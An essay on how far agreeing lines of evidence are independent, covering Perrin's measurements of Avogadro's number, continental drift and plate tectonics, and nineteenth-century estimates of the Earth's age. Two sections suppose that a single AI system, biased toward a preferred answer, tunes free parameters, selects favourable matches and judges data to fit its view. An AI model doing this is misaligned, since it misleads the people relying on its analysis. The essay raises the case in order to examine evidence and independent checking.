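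Furnace light, though seemingly unrelated, also gives a value for N. The spectrum inside a hot closed furnace depends only on its temperature, and Max Planck found a law for it with two constants. One of them, h, sets the size of the steps in which an oscillator takes up energy. The other, k, is the gas constant R per molecule, so N is R/k. Fitting the law to the brightness measured at many wavelengths gives both constants. The derivation uses statistics that Ludwig Boltzmann developed for gases, but it needs no spheres, collisions or friction.

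The simplest of the thirteen is to count the particles that radium emits, which become helium atoms. Each makes a flash on a phosphorescent screen. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger also counted them by the jerks of an electrometer needle, and the two counts agreed. A gram of radium by itself emits about 34 billion particles a second. In a year it produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium, which must then contain about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms. A gram molecule of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so a gram molecule of helium contains 62 × 10²² atoms. Marie Curie and André Debierne got 65 × 10²² with polonium, and Perrin's table has 64 × 10²². The calculation uses no theory of heat, but it assumes that one flash means one atom and that helium atoms do not pair up in the gas.

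### How many of the thirteen were separate?

Every row relies on Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Perrin says in his Nobel lecture, *Jean Baptiste Perrin*, that his research is based on it. Without it there would be no single N to measure. But the hypothesis doesn't make any particular value of N more likely, so it can't explain why the values are close.

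Other shared assumptions could also make the values agree. All four results from grains assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. Three of the four are within about 1 per cent of each other but about 14 per cent above the modern value. A shared error would produce a pattern like this, but there are too few values to establish that there was one.

The measurements on grains and on charged droplets both rely on Stokes' law. Experimenters used it to work out a droplet's size from the speed of its fall, and then found the charge the droplet carried. To get N, they divided the charge on a gramme molecule of ions by the charge on a single ion. If the friction on a small sphere were greater than Stokes' law predicts, both methods would give too high a value for N.

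The four radioactive results are more closely tied than they look, because in each one N is proportional to the number of particles counted. If observers missed one particle in ten, all four values would be a tenth too low.

A fair count is therefore about six routes: gas friction, grains, scattered light (the clouded fluid and the sky), furnace light, droplets and radioactivity. A stricter reader would count three, merging the first four because they all treat heat as the average motion of a great many small parts and use statistical methods that Maxwell and Boltzmann developed.

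To see what difference this makes, suppose that without atoms each route could have given any value in a thousandfold range, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale. The highest value in the table is 25 per cent above the lowest, and a second route would give a value within 25 per cent of the first about one time in fifteen. Thirteen separate routes would all agree that closely with the first by chance about once in 190 trillion attempts, compared with once in about 890,000 for six routes and once in 240 for three. The thousandfold range is invented, but on any reasonable range, counting the thirteen rows as separate routes exaggerates the evidence enormously.

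Coko describes Robert Hudson's view that Perrin trusted the height distribution most and used it to test the other methods. If so, Perrin was judging other people's results by his own. He could also be severe about them. Erich Regener had used polonium to measure the charge on a single ion and got 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Perrin wrote that this value was not certain, because atoms recoiling from radioactive decay might have carried extra charge into the apparatus. The worry was physically sensible, but Regener's figure is almost exactly the modern one and gives an N of about 60, whereas Perrin's grains had given him 68.

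### What the agreement established

Van Fraassen thinks philosophers have misread the episode. On his account, Perrin completed the "empirical grounding" of the kinetic theory. This grounding requires that measurement can determine each important quantity in a theory and that different ways of measuring the same quantity agree. The measurements may rely on the theory itself. Someone who hangs two weights over a pulley and times their fall can calculate the ratio of their masses, but only by assuming Newton's laws. A follower of Descartes who rejected those laws would not accept that the experiment had measured mass. Similarly, someone can use a grain's wandering to measure N only if they already accept much of kinetic theory. Perrin assumed from the start that fluids consist of particles.

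Van Fraassen himself insists that this doesn't make the agreement automatic. In the 1820s and 1830s Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, hoping to improve the atomic theory. The resulting atomic weights were inconsistent, and he wished he could remove the word "atom" from chemistry. Later the kinetic theory predicted that for a gas of smooth, rigid spheres, the ratio of its two specific heats (at constant pressure and at constant volume) would be 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. Allowing the molecules to rotate and vibrate did not help. Maxwell thought in 1860 that this discrepancy overturned the hypothesis, and it was still troubling physicists when Perrin was working. Perrin discusses the problem at length in *Atoms* and looks to quanta of energy for the answer, but his table has no row for specific heats.

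So a physicist can assume that molecules exist and still get conflicting numbers. This supports the usual reading, although its defenders disagree about how Perrin's argument works. In Coko's summary, Wesley Salmon treats it as an argument that real molecules are the common cause of all the agreeing results. Stathis Psillos finds Bayesian reasoning and a crucial experiment in it. Peter Achinstein also argues that the results are evidence for atoms. Van Fraassen points out that Achinstein's argument assumes a minimum starting probability for the atomic hypothesis and concludes only that the probability rises, but consilience need not show more than that.

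Perrin noticed that eliminating N from the thirteen equations that contain it leaves twelve that relate only observable quantities. With one of them, we can predict how fast tiny spheres will diffuse through water from the brightness of the yellow light emitted by a furnace of molten iron. Van Fraassen cites the corresponding passage in Perrin's earlier monograph to show how empirical the work was. But a defender of atoms can reasonably ask why the light from a furnace should be connected to diffusion in water. Van Fraassen describes what the connection did for the theory but leaves that question open.

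Some of the evidence for atoms did not depend on different methods giving the same value. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, argues that the main evidence came from Perrin's detailed tests of Brownian movement. Mayo (1986) explains that physicists regarded the question of what causes this movement as a test of the kinetic theory against classical thermodynamics. Through a good microscope, anyone can see a grain denser than water sometimes rise by itself, taking the energy from the heat of the water. Classical thermodynamics, read as an exact law, forbids this.

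The most thorough reassessment, Smith and Seth's *Brownian motion and molecular reality* (2020), is more cautious than the defenders and argues that the experiments gave very little access to the molecules themselves. Their chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* examines what Perrin's results show if we do not assume that a grain's energy matches a molecule's. They consider the results as a test of the claim that molecules cause the motion, as a way of fixing the theory's parameters, and as a visible parallel to what molecules supposedly do, and find that each gave some support, but less than people have generally claimed. They do find it conclusive that small, random, unceasing fluctuations occur in the liquid, and that a continuous fluid could not behave like that. They also admire the experiments as measurements of a quantity that nobody could reach directly. Miyake and Smith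 (2023), in *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy*, would look to the period after the late 1920s, when stable measurements of molecular properties first became possible, to settle the philosophical dispute.

Their caution is persuasive about the grains alone. It is less persuasive about the grains and radium together, because counting helium atoms does not rely on the assumption they question. Together, the two results support a value for Avogadro's number and some kind of discrete structure in matter, but not the hard elastic spheres in Perrin's models, which physicists soon gave up.

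### If one system had supplied every theory

Now suppose that the laboratories and their readings stay the same, but one AI system wrote all the theory that Maxwell, Einstein, Planck and the others supplied. Atoms do not exist, and the system is strongly biased toward a value of N near 65. It will use any freedom a route allows to bring that route's result close to 65.

Calculating N from gas friction lets the system choose the gas, the shape of the molecules and the numerical factor in Maxwell's formula. Some versions of the formula have 0.31 in place of a third, which by itself changes N by about a fifth. The system would also look for an error like Clausius's, which gave 175, because the result would look wrong, but it might never notice an error that moved 45 to 62. The close match would therefore mean little, although such choices could hardly hide a value a hundred times too large.

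The route that uses the height of the grains is much harder to adjust, because it assumes that a grain's average energy equals a molecule's, and that assumption has no number to tune. A system that gave the grains 1.4 times the energy would have to explain why, and experimenters could repeat the count with grains of other sizes. This route's agreement with another that didn't use the same assumption would still need explaining. Measurements of displacement, rotation and diffusion would add little, because one mistake about energy would affect them all.

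Light from the sky is weak evidence anyway, because dust in the air also scatters light and the theorist has to decide how much to allow for it. Even Perrin did not trust the result. The clouded fluid is a cleaner case, but its analysis relies on the same theory of fluctuations.

The evidence from furnace light would hold up well, because Planck's law has to fit the whole spectrum and that fit fixes k. The step from k to N is riskier, because it shares an assumption with the theory of the grains about the average energy of each small part of a warm body. If that assumption were wrong by some factor, the two estimates of N could both be wrong and still agree.

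For the droplet method, outsiders could check Stokes' law on spheres of known size, but they would still have to accept that the charge on a droplet comes in the same units as the charge on an ion in solution.

The radioactive routes differ in how much choice they leave the theorist. To get N from the charge on the particles, the theorist must say how many units each one carries. Rutherford and Geiger's measurement gives 31 for one unit, 62 for two and 93 for three, so a system that expected 65 would naturally prefer two. The route from lost radium depends on radium's half-life. Perrin used about 2,000 years, and substituting the modern figure of about 1,600 would change his result from 71 to 56. The energy route leaves less room for choice because it depends on the speeds of the particles and the heat they release. The helium route leaves the least, since the theorist can adjust only the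 number of particles that the counters missed, and the use of two kinds of counter limits that adjustment.

The agreement between the helium count and either the grain or the furnace measurement is therefore the hardest to explain without atoms. A single mistake would have to distort a count of flashes and an average energy by the same factor, and it is difficult to think of one that would.

The illustration with the thousandfold range gives a rough idea of the loss. If the system could shift each result by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, about the difference between oxygen and argon, a second route would match the first by luck about one time in five or six instead of one in fifteen. Six routes would all match by luck once in about 5,000 attempts instead of 890,000, and three would match once in 30 instead of 240. The ceiling of 1/c also applies if the system might carry a shared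 error that no one has thought of. These figures also assume that the system never handled the readings. If it had judged whether Regener's polonium result was sound, it would have had the same reason as Perrin to doubt it.

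## Facts fixed before the theory: continental drift and plate tectonics

Geologists heard two arguments, about fifty years apart, that continents move. In both, the theorists relied mostly on observations that other people had made for other reasons. Alfred Wegener first presented his argument in 1912, and it convinced few geologists. The argument of the 1960s convinced most of them within a few years and led to plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large, rigid, moving plates. Both arguments drew on agreement across several fields, so the number of fields cannot explain why only one succeeded.

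### Wegener's case

Wegener (1880–1930), a German meteorologist, claimed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which split and drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America look as if they once fit together. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic, are found in both Brazil and southern Africa. Some mountain belts stop at one coast and seem to continue on the other. Ancient ice sheets left debris in India, which makes more sense if India was once much nearer the South Pole.

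In *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, Wegener compared this to fitting together a torn newspaper and checking that the lines of print run across the tear. If one matching line gave odds of ten to one in favor of the theory, he reasoned, six independent lines would give odds of a million to one, though he conceded that the figures might look exaggerated. He multiplied the odds, as in the island example, and made no allowance for a shared error.

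The American palaeobotanist Edward Berry doubted that Wegener's lines of evidence were a fair sample. According to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016), Berry called the theory "a selective search through the literature for corroborative evidence" and complained that it ignored most of the facts against it. The prominent American geologist Bailey Willis called Wegener "an advocate rather than an impartial investigator".

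Wegener's matches across the Atlantic are much weaker evidence for drift if he published only the comparisons that favoured it. Suppose that a comparison always matches if the continents were once joined, and matches one time in ten if they never were. Six matches in six attempts would then be a million times more likely if the continents had been joined. But if Wegener had made sixty comparisons and published only six that matched, he would have had about a 56 per cent chance of finding at least six matches even if the continents had never been joined. To a reader who knew only that he had found six, that result would be less than twice as likely if the continents had been joined. Nobody knows how many comparisons he really made.

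Some critics also cited facts that they thought counted against Wegener's theory. The palaeontologist Charles Schuchert tried to fit the coasts together himself and reported gaps of as much as 1,500 miles (*The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, 1928). When he placed Newfoundland against Ireland and the eastern tip of Brazil in the bend of Africa, Central America ended up 1,200 miles from South America.

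Continental drift is usually said to have been rejected because Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested the centrifugal force of the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the sun and moon, but *Wegener Continental Drift* explains that both were orders of magnitude too weak. In *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, the geophysicist Fred Vine (1966) listed the lack of a plausible mechanism among the main obstacles in the forty-year controversy.

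In *Plate tectonics*, Oreskes (2011) thinks that geologists did not reject drift for this reason, and argues that they badly needed a new theory. The discovery of radioactive heat had undermined the old one, which explained mountains as wrinkles in a cooling, shrinking Earth. In 1921 the geologist Reginald Daly was already complaining about a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". The dates give her some support, since most geologists remained unconvinced for more than thirty years after the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed, in the late 1920s, that slow currents of hot rock carry the continents. Vine credits Holmes with perhaps the earliest version of the idea that geologists accepted in the 1960s.

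Wegener's selection of evidence was not his critics' only objection. Many dismissed him as an outsider, a "mere meteorologist" in the United States Geological Survey's description of their attitude. Historians often blame a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists for turning American geologists against drift. Its published volume included papers by Willis, Berry, Schuchert and Wegener himself. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes both that the symposium had this effect and that its papers were strong enough to justify rejecting drift. Other people later added evidence that Wegener had not selected. Hamilton, in *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time*, credits several of Wegener's few supporters with powerful new evidence, and singles out the 1937 book by the South African Alexander du Toit. If selection had been the only worry, du Toit should have changed more minds than he did.

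Still, a mechanism would not have answered Berry's complaint. Wegener could not alter the fossils and rocks, which were in place long before he wrote about them, but he could choose which ones to compare and decide how close a match had to be. An AI system that has read the whole geological literature has the same freedom and many more facts to choose from.

### A timescale from lava

The argument of the 1960s relied on a record that geologists had made while studying something else. As lava cools, its minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and keep it. Some old lavas are magnetized in the opposite direction from today's field, and a natural explanation is that the field itself has reversed. Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple wanted to know when those reversals happened. The summary of their paper *Reversals of the earth's magnetic field* (1964) describes the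 results as information on the time and frequency of reversals, and doesn't mention oceans or continents.

They dated each lava from the argon that its radioactive potassium had produced, much as the physicists date the mineral on the island. Lavas of the same age on different continents had the same polarity. Malinverno, in *Walter Pitman, magnetic anomalies, seafloor spreading, and the geologic time scale*, describes the resulting timescale as about ten intervals of alternating polarity, reaching back 3.4 million years.

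Meanwhile, ships with magnetometers had found long stripes of ocean floor where the magnetic field is alternately slightly stronger and slightly weaker than expected. In November 1962 HMS *Owen* surveyed part of the Carlsberg Ridge, an underwater mountain chain in the Indian Ocean. Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge picked out two underwater volcanoes from the survey, and a computer calculation suggested that one had reversed magnetism. Vine and Matthews (1963) proposed in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges* that about half the ocean crust also had reversed magnetism.

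Vine and Matthews explained this by combining two published ideas. Harry Hess and Robert Dietz had suggested that new ocean floor forms at the ridges and spreads away on both sides. If the earth's magnetic field also reverses from time to time, each strip of new floor will keep the polarity the field had when the strip formed, and the stripes on either side of the ridge will match. Vine and Matthews cited an early paper by Cox's group but did not try to match the stripes to it in detail. They also admitted that strips of strongly and weakly magnetic rock could produce the same pattern without any reversals.

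Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently. The Geological Survey of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* records that two journals rejected it as too speculative, a few months before *Nature* published the Cambridge version. Geologists now call it the Vine-Matthews-Morley hypothesis. The independent discovery is only weak evidence that the hypothesis was true, because both versions combined the same recent ideas.

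### One number to adjust

The hypothesis gives a simple rule for where each stripe should end:

distance from the ridge = spreading rate × age of the reversal

A theorist who can change the spreading rate between one reversal and the next can make any set of magnetic stripes fit any timescale with the same number of reversals. But if the rate has to stay constant, that one number and the timescale determine the position of every stripe boundary on both sides of the ridge.

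In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson made an early attempt to match the timescale of magnetic reversals to the stripes over the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off Vancouver Island. The timescale then put the last reversal at a million years ago. They could make the two fit only if the seafloor had spread at a very erratic rate, averaging 1.5 centimetres a year on each side of the ridge. Whewell's definition rules out this sort of adjustment, and several geologists were not persuaded.

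Then Doell and Dalrymple (1966), in *Geomagnetic polarity epochs*, reported new results from six lava domes in New Mexico. The results moved the last reversal to about 0.7 million years ago and revealed a short period of normal polarity about 0.9 million years ago, named the Jaramillo event. Using the earlier timescale, Vine and Wilson had matched two narrow peaks near the ridge to an event about a million years too old. With the correction, the spreading rate at Juan de Fuca was nearly constant, at 2.9 centimetres a year. Vine remarked that he and Wilson could have predicted the Jaramillo event if they had had more faith in a steady rate.

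So the timescale did change between the two attempts, in a way that made the stripes fit better. But the people who changed it did so by dating lava on land. If Vine himself had moved the last reversal and added an event to smooth out his rates, the improved fit would have been very weak evidence.

The research ship *Eltanin* recorded the clearest stripes on several crossings of the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge in 1965. Pitman and Heirtzler (1966), in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, showed that the profile from one crossing was symmetric out to about 500 kilometres, even in features about a thousandth as strong as the Earth's field. The stripes fitted the known reversals if the seafloor was spreading at 4.5 centimetres a year on each side. With spreading at 1 centimetre a year, the same sequence generally matched the Reykjanes Ridge near Iceland well. The table applies the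 rule to the reversal dates that Pitman and Heirtzler list for the last 3.4 million years.

| Reversal (million years ago) | Distance at 4.5 cm a year (Pacific-Antarctic Ridge) | Distance at 1 cm a year (Reykjanes Ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 31.5 km | 7 km |
| 0.90 | 40.5 km | 9 km |
| 0.95 | 42.8 km | 9.5 km |
| 1.80 | 81 km | 18 km |
| 1.95 | 87.8 km | 19.5 km |
| 2.40 | 108 km | 24 km |
| 3.00 | 135 km | 30 km |
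| 3.20 | 144 km | 32 km |
| 3.40 | 153 km | 34 km |

Any one boundary is enough to calculate the spreading rate, and the other eight on that side of the ridge and the nine on the other side can then be used to test it. The fast-spreading Pacific ridge is a better place to look than Reykjanes, where the Jaramillo event occupies a strip only half a kilometre wide, too narrow to show up clearly from the surface.

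Neil Opdyke and his colleagues measured the magnetic polarity of deep-sea sediment cores from around Antarctica and found the same reversals, including the Jaramillo event. In a core, the reversals lie one below another, at depths that depend on how fast the sediment settled. The lavas, the sediment and the sea floor therefore recorded the same pattern through different processes, and an error in the settling rate could not produce a matching error in the spreading rate.

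Berry could have asked whether the oceanographers had picked their best profiles, since the best-known *Eltanin* crossing was the most symmetric of the four that Pitman and Heirtzler published. Vine, unlike Wegener, had an answer. He looked at about 100 available crossings of the world's ridges and found good agreement in all but two areas, the Labrador Sea and a ridge south-east of South Africa. He suggested that neither ridge was still spreading. Seismic surveys supported him on the Labrador Sea, but the other ridge is spreading very slowly, so he had explained away a failure with a false assumption. But he had reported the failure, so readers could judge it for themselves.

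### Ten earthquakes

In 1965 Wilson also pointed out that sea-floor spreading made an odd prediction about earthquakes. The crest of an ocean ridge runs in segments that are offset sideways at fracture zones. Suppose that, seen from across a fracture zone, the next segment lies to the right. If a straight ridge had broken and its pieces had slid apart, the ground across the fracture should still be moving to the right. But if both segments formed where they are, and new floor spreads out from each, the ground across the fracture between the two crests should be moving to the left. Beyond the crests, both sides move in the same direction, so there should be few earthquakes there. Wilson called such a fracture a transform fault.

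The seismologist Lynn Sykes tested this on 17 earthquakes from 1962 to 1966. The first jolt that reaches a distant station is up or down depending on how the fault slipped, so readings from many directions reveal the slip. A new worldwide network of more than 125 stations, which the United States had set up mainly to detect nuclear tests, made such readings much more reliable. Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, found that fewer than 1 per cent of the readings conflicted with the slip he inferred, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in many earlier studies. Ten of the earthquakes were on fracture zones, and all ten had slipped in the direction Wilson had predicted. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 1,024. Nearly all the earthquake activity on the fracture zones also lay between the ridge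 crests.

Sykes made all the readings himself, and he knew what Wilson had predicted. If he had unconsciously favoured one answer in doubtful cases, the ten results would share that error. But two other seismologists, Stauder and Bollinger, had already analysed seven of the 17 earthquakes. By Sykes's account, they had not noticed that the sideways-slipping ones lay on fracture zones, so they had no reason to lean towards Wilson. Several of their solutions still agree with Wilson's prediction, and that agreement is valuable because they were not looking for it. Sykes didn't treat it as a full test, because their examples were all of one of the two mirror-image kinds of transform fault.

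### How separate were the groups?

The scientists of the 1960s knew one another. Vine discussed Pitman and Heirtzler's paper with them and reviewed the manuscript, and they used a rate for Reykjanes that he had given them in a personal communication. Vine used their unpublished data, and thanked Hess and Opdyke for discussions. Pitman, Heirtzler and Sykes all worked at the Lamont Geological Observatory of Columbia University, where Opdyke's group also measured its cores. These scientists read the same journals, and most of them were testing the same recent idea.

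Judged by how separately the theorists worked, this was a fairly weak case. Talk between the groups could have influenced which profiles they published and which stripe they matched to which reversal, but not what the *Eltanin*'s magnetometer had recorded in the Southern Ocean or how much argon a lava dome in New Mexico contained. The stripes and the timescale were separate facts, and the theory left so little freedom in matching them that the conversations did not matter much.

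The groups also shared the assumption that ridges spread at a steady rate. Vine could partly check this by plotting the stripes of the Juan de Fuca Ridge and the East Pacific Rise against the timescale. Both lines had small kinks at the same dates, though the ridges are 11,000 kilometres apart. Either both ridges had changed speed together or the timescale was slightly wrong, and he thought an error in the timescale was more likely.

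A different shared error would have gone unnoticed. Every age came from potassium-argon dating, so if the method had made all the lavas 6 per cent too young, each spreading rate would have come out about 6 per cent too high and the stripes would have fitted just as well. The match between the stripes and the timescale was excellent evidence for the pattern of reversals and for spreading, but it could not test how fast the plates move. Vine had one rough check on speed. Volcanic rocks in Scotland and Greenland, about 60 million years old, probably mark when the two began to separate. The Reykjanes Ridge lies in the middle of an ocean floor about 1,200 kilometres wide, so each side grew by about 600 kilometres in 60 million years, or 1 centimetre a year. This rate agrees with the stripes, but the age of the rocks also came from potassium-argon dating.

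### Rates from space

By the 1980s, geodesists could measure plate motion directly. They used radio telescopes, lasers aimed at satellites and later GPS to fix the positions of stations on different plates, and repeated the measurements over several years. The measured rates were close to those in the standard geological model, which averages motion over the past few million years. DeMets (1994) reports that they were on average 6 per cent slower, give or take 1 per cent.

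The error was mostly in the timescale. Other researchers had recently revised the dates of the reversals, using the regular traces that slow changes in the Earth's orbit leave in sediments. The new dates were older, so the same stripes implied slower spreading, and the average discrepancy fell to less than 2 per cent. The stripes had all shared the dating error, so measuring more of them could not have exposed it, and finding it required a dating method that did not depend on argon.

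The agreement is still not perfect. *REVEL* (Sella, Mao and colleagues, 2001) compared satellite measurements from 1993 to 2000 with the revised geological model and found that they agreed within the uncertainties for about two thirds of the plate pairs tested. Some of the differences in the remaining pairs may be real, since a plate can change speed over three million years.

The comparison is also not completely independent. Positions on a moving Earth need a frame of reference, and Ma, Watkins and Heflin explain in *Global Reference Frame* that the international frame took its overall plate motion from the geological model. This does not affect comparisons of the motion between two stations that geodesists have measured, because rotating the whole frame does not change that motion. But if the model had filled in the velocity of a poorly measured station, comparing that velocity with the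 model would not test the model.

### If one system had written the theory

If one AI system had proposed sea-floor spreading, the Vine-Matthews-Morley hypothesis and transform faults, and everyone else's records had stayed the same, the case for moving continents would be only slightly weaker. The system could choose a spreading rate for each ridge, and it could match a stripe to the wrong reversal, as Vine and Wilson did, but it could not choose the dates of the lavas. It would probably have read those dates during training, and whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting facts than for fitting known ones is a separate dispute. Vine also knew the dates, and he had only one number to adjust to fit them, the spreading rate.

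An AI system in Wegener's position would be much less convincing than one whose theory matched the timescale of magnetic reversals, although others had established its facts just as firmly. It could present only the matching examples from thousands of fossils and rock formations. Selecting matches from the reversal timescale is harder because it is a single sequence, and leaving out an awkward reversal also throws off the spacing of the others. Readers could have removed much of the doubt about Wegener by choosing the comparisons themselves before he saw the results, and they could do the same with an AI system.

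The case also weakens if the system produces the records as well as the theory. Dating lava takes judgement, because a rock may have lost argon or picked up extra. A system that favoured a steady spreading rate at Juan de Fuca would have had a reason to look for a reversal near 0.9 million years. There were only six domes in New Mexico, so judging one or two unreliable might have made the Jaramillo event appear or disappear. The event's agreement with the stripes would then depend partly on that preference.

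Human scientists have also used the theory to reconstruct a record, though they did so openly. In 1968 Heirtzler, Dickson and colleagues extended the timescale to about 80 million years by assuming that the South Atlantic had spread at a constant rate and calculating ages from the spacing of its stripes and a single date of 3.35 million years. The South Atlantic stripes were therefore bound to agree with the timescale, so their agreement was not evidence. Finding the same sequence in other oceans still supported the pattern but did not confirm the ages. Malinverno quotes the group's warning that the possible error "cannot be overemphasized".

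The drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* soon provided an outside check on the magnetic ages. It drilled through the sediment at several distances from the South Atlantic ridge, and palaeontologists used fossils to date the oldest sediment in each hole. The fossil ages agreed with the magnetic ages to within a few million years. If one AI system had both extended the magnetic timescale and identified the fossils, readers would have needed someone else to re-examine the fossils, preferably without knowing which hole they came from.

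## Agreement from a shared omission: nineteenth-century estimates of the Earth's age

Several fields can also agree on a date that is wrong. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. By the early 1890s, scientists had estimated its age from its own heat, the Sun's heat, the tides and the thickness of sedimentary rock, and most of them accepted a figure of 100 million years or less. An 1899 estimate based on the salt in the sea was similar.

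The most influential of these scientists was the physicist William Thomson (1824–1907), better known as Lord Kelvin. In the middle of the century, many British geologists followed Charles Lyell in treating past time as practically unlimited. Kelvin thought this violated the laws of thermodynamics, which he had helped to establish.

### Kelvin's three calculations

Kelvin's 1862 paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* starts with a ball of rock that has just solidified and is equally hot throughout. It then loses heat only by conduction. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness in today's mines gives the age:

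age = T² / (πκG²)

T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through the rock. Kelvin set T at 7,000°F, roughly the melting point of rock. He set G at 1°F in 50 feet, though measurements ranged from 1°F in 110 feet to 1°F in 15 feet. He based κ on rocks near Edinburgh, and his figures imply a value of about 400 square feet a year. These values gave an age of 98 million years. Because T is squared, a starting temperature of 10,000°F would have doubled that age. Kelvin admitted that physicists knew little about how very hot rock behaves, and he allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million years.

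In the 1840s, the law of conservation of energy made the Sun's heat a serious problem for physicists, as *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016) explains. Kelvin calculated that the most energetic chemical reaction known could keep the Sun going for only about 3,000 years. He adopted Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that the Sun had formed from smaller bodies falling together, which turned their gravitational energy into heat. That would supply about 20 million years of sunlight at the present rate. Half of the heat might have escaped at once, leaving enough for 10 million years, but if the Sun was much denser at its centre, there could have been enough for 50 or 100 million. Kelvin concluded that the Sun had probably not shone for 100 million years and almost certainly not for 500 million. In the version he reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (1889), he allowed for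 "sources now unknown to us" only when discussing how long the Sun would last.

Kelvin added an argument from the tides in an 1868 address, *On Geological Time*. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, so the Earth must once have spun faster. A molten planet that spins faster bulges more at the equator, and Kelvin assumed that the bulge froze in place when the rock solidified. Because today's bulge nearly matches today's spin, he concluded that the Earth could not have solidified very long ago. He could not give a precise date, but he thought the Earth's shape was compatible with solidification 100 million years ago and not 10 billion years ago, when the planet would have been spinning twice as fast as it does now.

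The ranges narrowed over the next thirty years. *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (Burchfield, 1975), the main history of the subject, traces Kelvin's upper limit for the Earth's age from 400 million years in 1862 to 100 million in 1868 (at least for the time life had existed) and 50 million in 1876. In 1897 Kelvin endorsed a figure of 24 million from the American geologist Clarence King. King had kept the measured rise of temperature with depth but argued that the Earth could be solid throughout only if it had started at about half the temperature Kelvin had assumed. By the formula above, halving the starting temperature gives a quarter of the age. Kelvin had also cut his estimate of the Sun's age to about 20 million years, so his two best-known methods now nearly agreed.

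Better measurements would not have exposed the mistake. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) reports that repeating the cooling calculation with modern values still gives an age of between 24 million and 96 million years.

### Sediment and salt

Geologists had their own method, which was to divide the estimated total thickness of the sedimentary rocks by the rate at which sediment builds up. John Phillips of Oxford based his rate on the mud carried by the Ganges and got 96 million years. He did this before Kelvin published his first estimates, and Kelvin was pleased to hear of it.

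Later estimates were less clearly independent of Kelvin's. In 1878 Samuel Haughton, a geologist in Dublin, took the rocks to be 177,200 feet thick. He assumed that erosion lowers the land by a foot in about 3,000 years and that the sediment spreads over the whole sea floor, where a foot would take 8,616 years to build up. At that rate, the rocks would have taken about 1.5 billion years to form. Haughton divided this figure by ten, without explanation, and published 153 million years. Burchfield thinks Haughton wanted to bring his estimate into line with the growing opinion that the Earth's history was short.

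Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, used the same thickness and rate of erosion. But he assumed that the sediment settled only in a strip about thirty miles wide along the coasts, where it would build up nineteen times faster than the land wore down. He got 28 million years since the start of the Cambrian, the period of the oldest rocks then known to be rich in fossils. His guess about where sediment settles had changed the estimate by a factor of more than fifty. Wallace said openly that he was working within Kelvin's limit.

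The engineer T. Mellard Reade opposed Kelvin in the 1870s with estimates of 526 million and 600 million years. By 1893 he had revised his assumptions, partly because an ocean survey had disproved one of them, and put the start of the Cambrian at 95 million years ago. He was glad to find this close to the estimate of Archibald Geikie, a leading Scottish geologist, who had taken his figure of 100 million years from Kelvin.

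Burchfield explains how this could happen without dishonesty. The rates of geological processes were so poorly known that the calculations needed an outside reference point, and the assumptions that seemed reasonable were usually those that gave results within Kelvin's 100 million years. Authors then repeated one another's totals without the assumptions behind them. The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait thought the cooling of the Earth limited its age to 10 or 15 million years, while the Sun limited it to 100 million. The astronomer Simon Newcomb thought the crust might be a billion years old but that the Sun had kept the Earth fit for life for only 10 million. Their reasons contradicted each other, yet for two decades people cited their similar totals as confirmation. George Darwin, Charles's son, calculated that the Moon had taken at least 54 million years to reach its present orbit, and writers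 cited even this minimum as evidence for a young Earth.

In 1899 John Joly of Dublin used a new method to estimate the Earth's age, dividing the sodium in the oceans by the amount that rivers add each year. After adjusting for possible errors in both directions, he settled on 80 to 90 million years. The method works only if nearly all the sodium stays in the sea. The geologist Osmond Fisher objected that sediments now dated to hundreds of millions of years ago contain about as much sodium as recent ones, which suggested that the sea had long been about as salty as it is now. His doubt was justified because sodium also leaves the sea, so Joly had measured roughly how long it stays there.

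### Heat that moved, and fuel nobody knew about

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, published his criticism of the cooling estimate in 1895. He accepted Kelvin's mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep interior no more easily than through surface rock. If it moves more easily, the interior keeps supplying heat to the crust, and the steep rise in temperature with depth can last far longer. If the interior conducted heat ten times better than the crust, Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age had to be multiplied by 56. If a solid layer 50 kilometres thick lay over a convecting fluid, the measurements fitted any age up to two or three billion years.

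Kelvin knew from the tides that the Earth was as rigid as steel, and he took this to rule out convection. Perry replied that although "solid rock is not like cobbler's wax", a billion years is a long time and the forces are great. Rock can resist a tide that lasts for hours and still flow over millions of years. According to American Scientist, Kelvin missed this point completely, and apparently so did everyone else.

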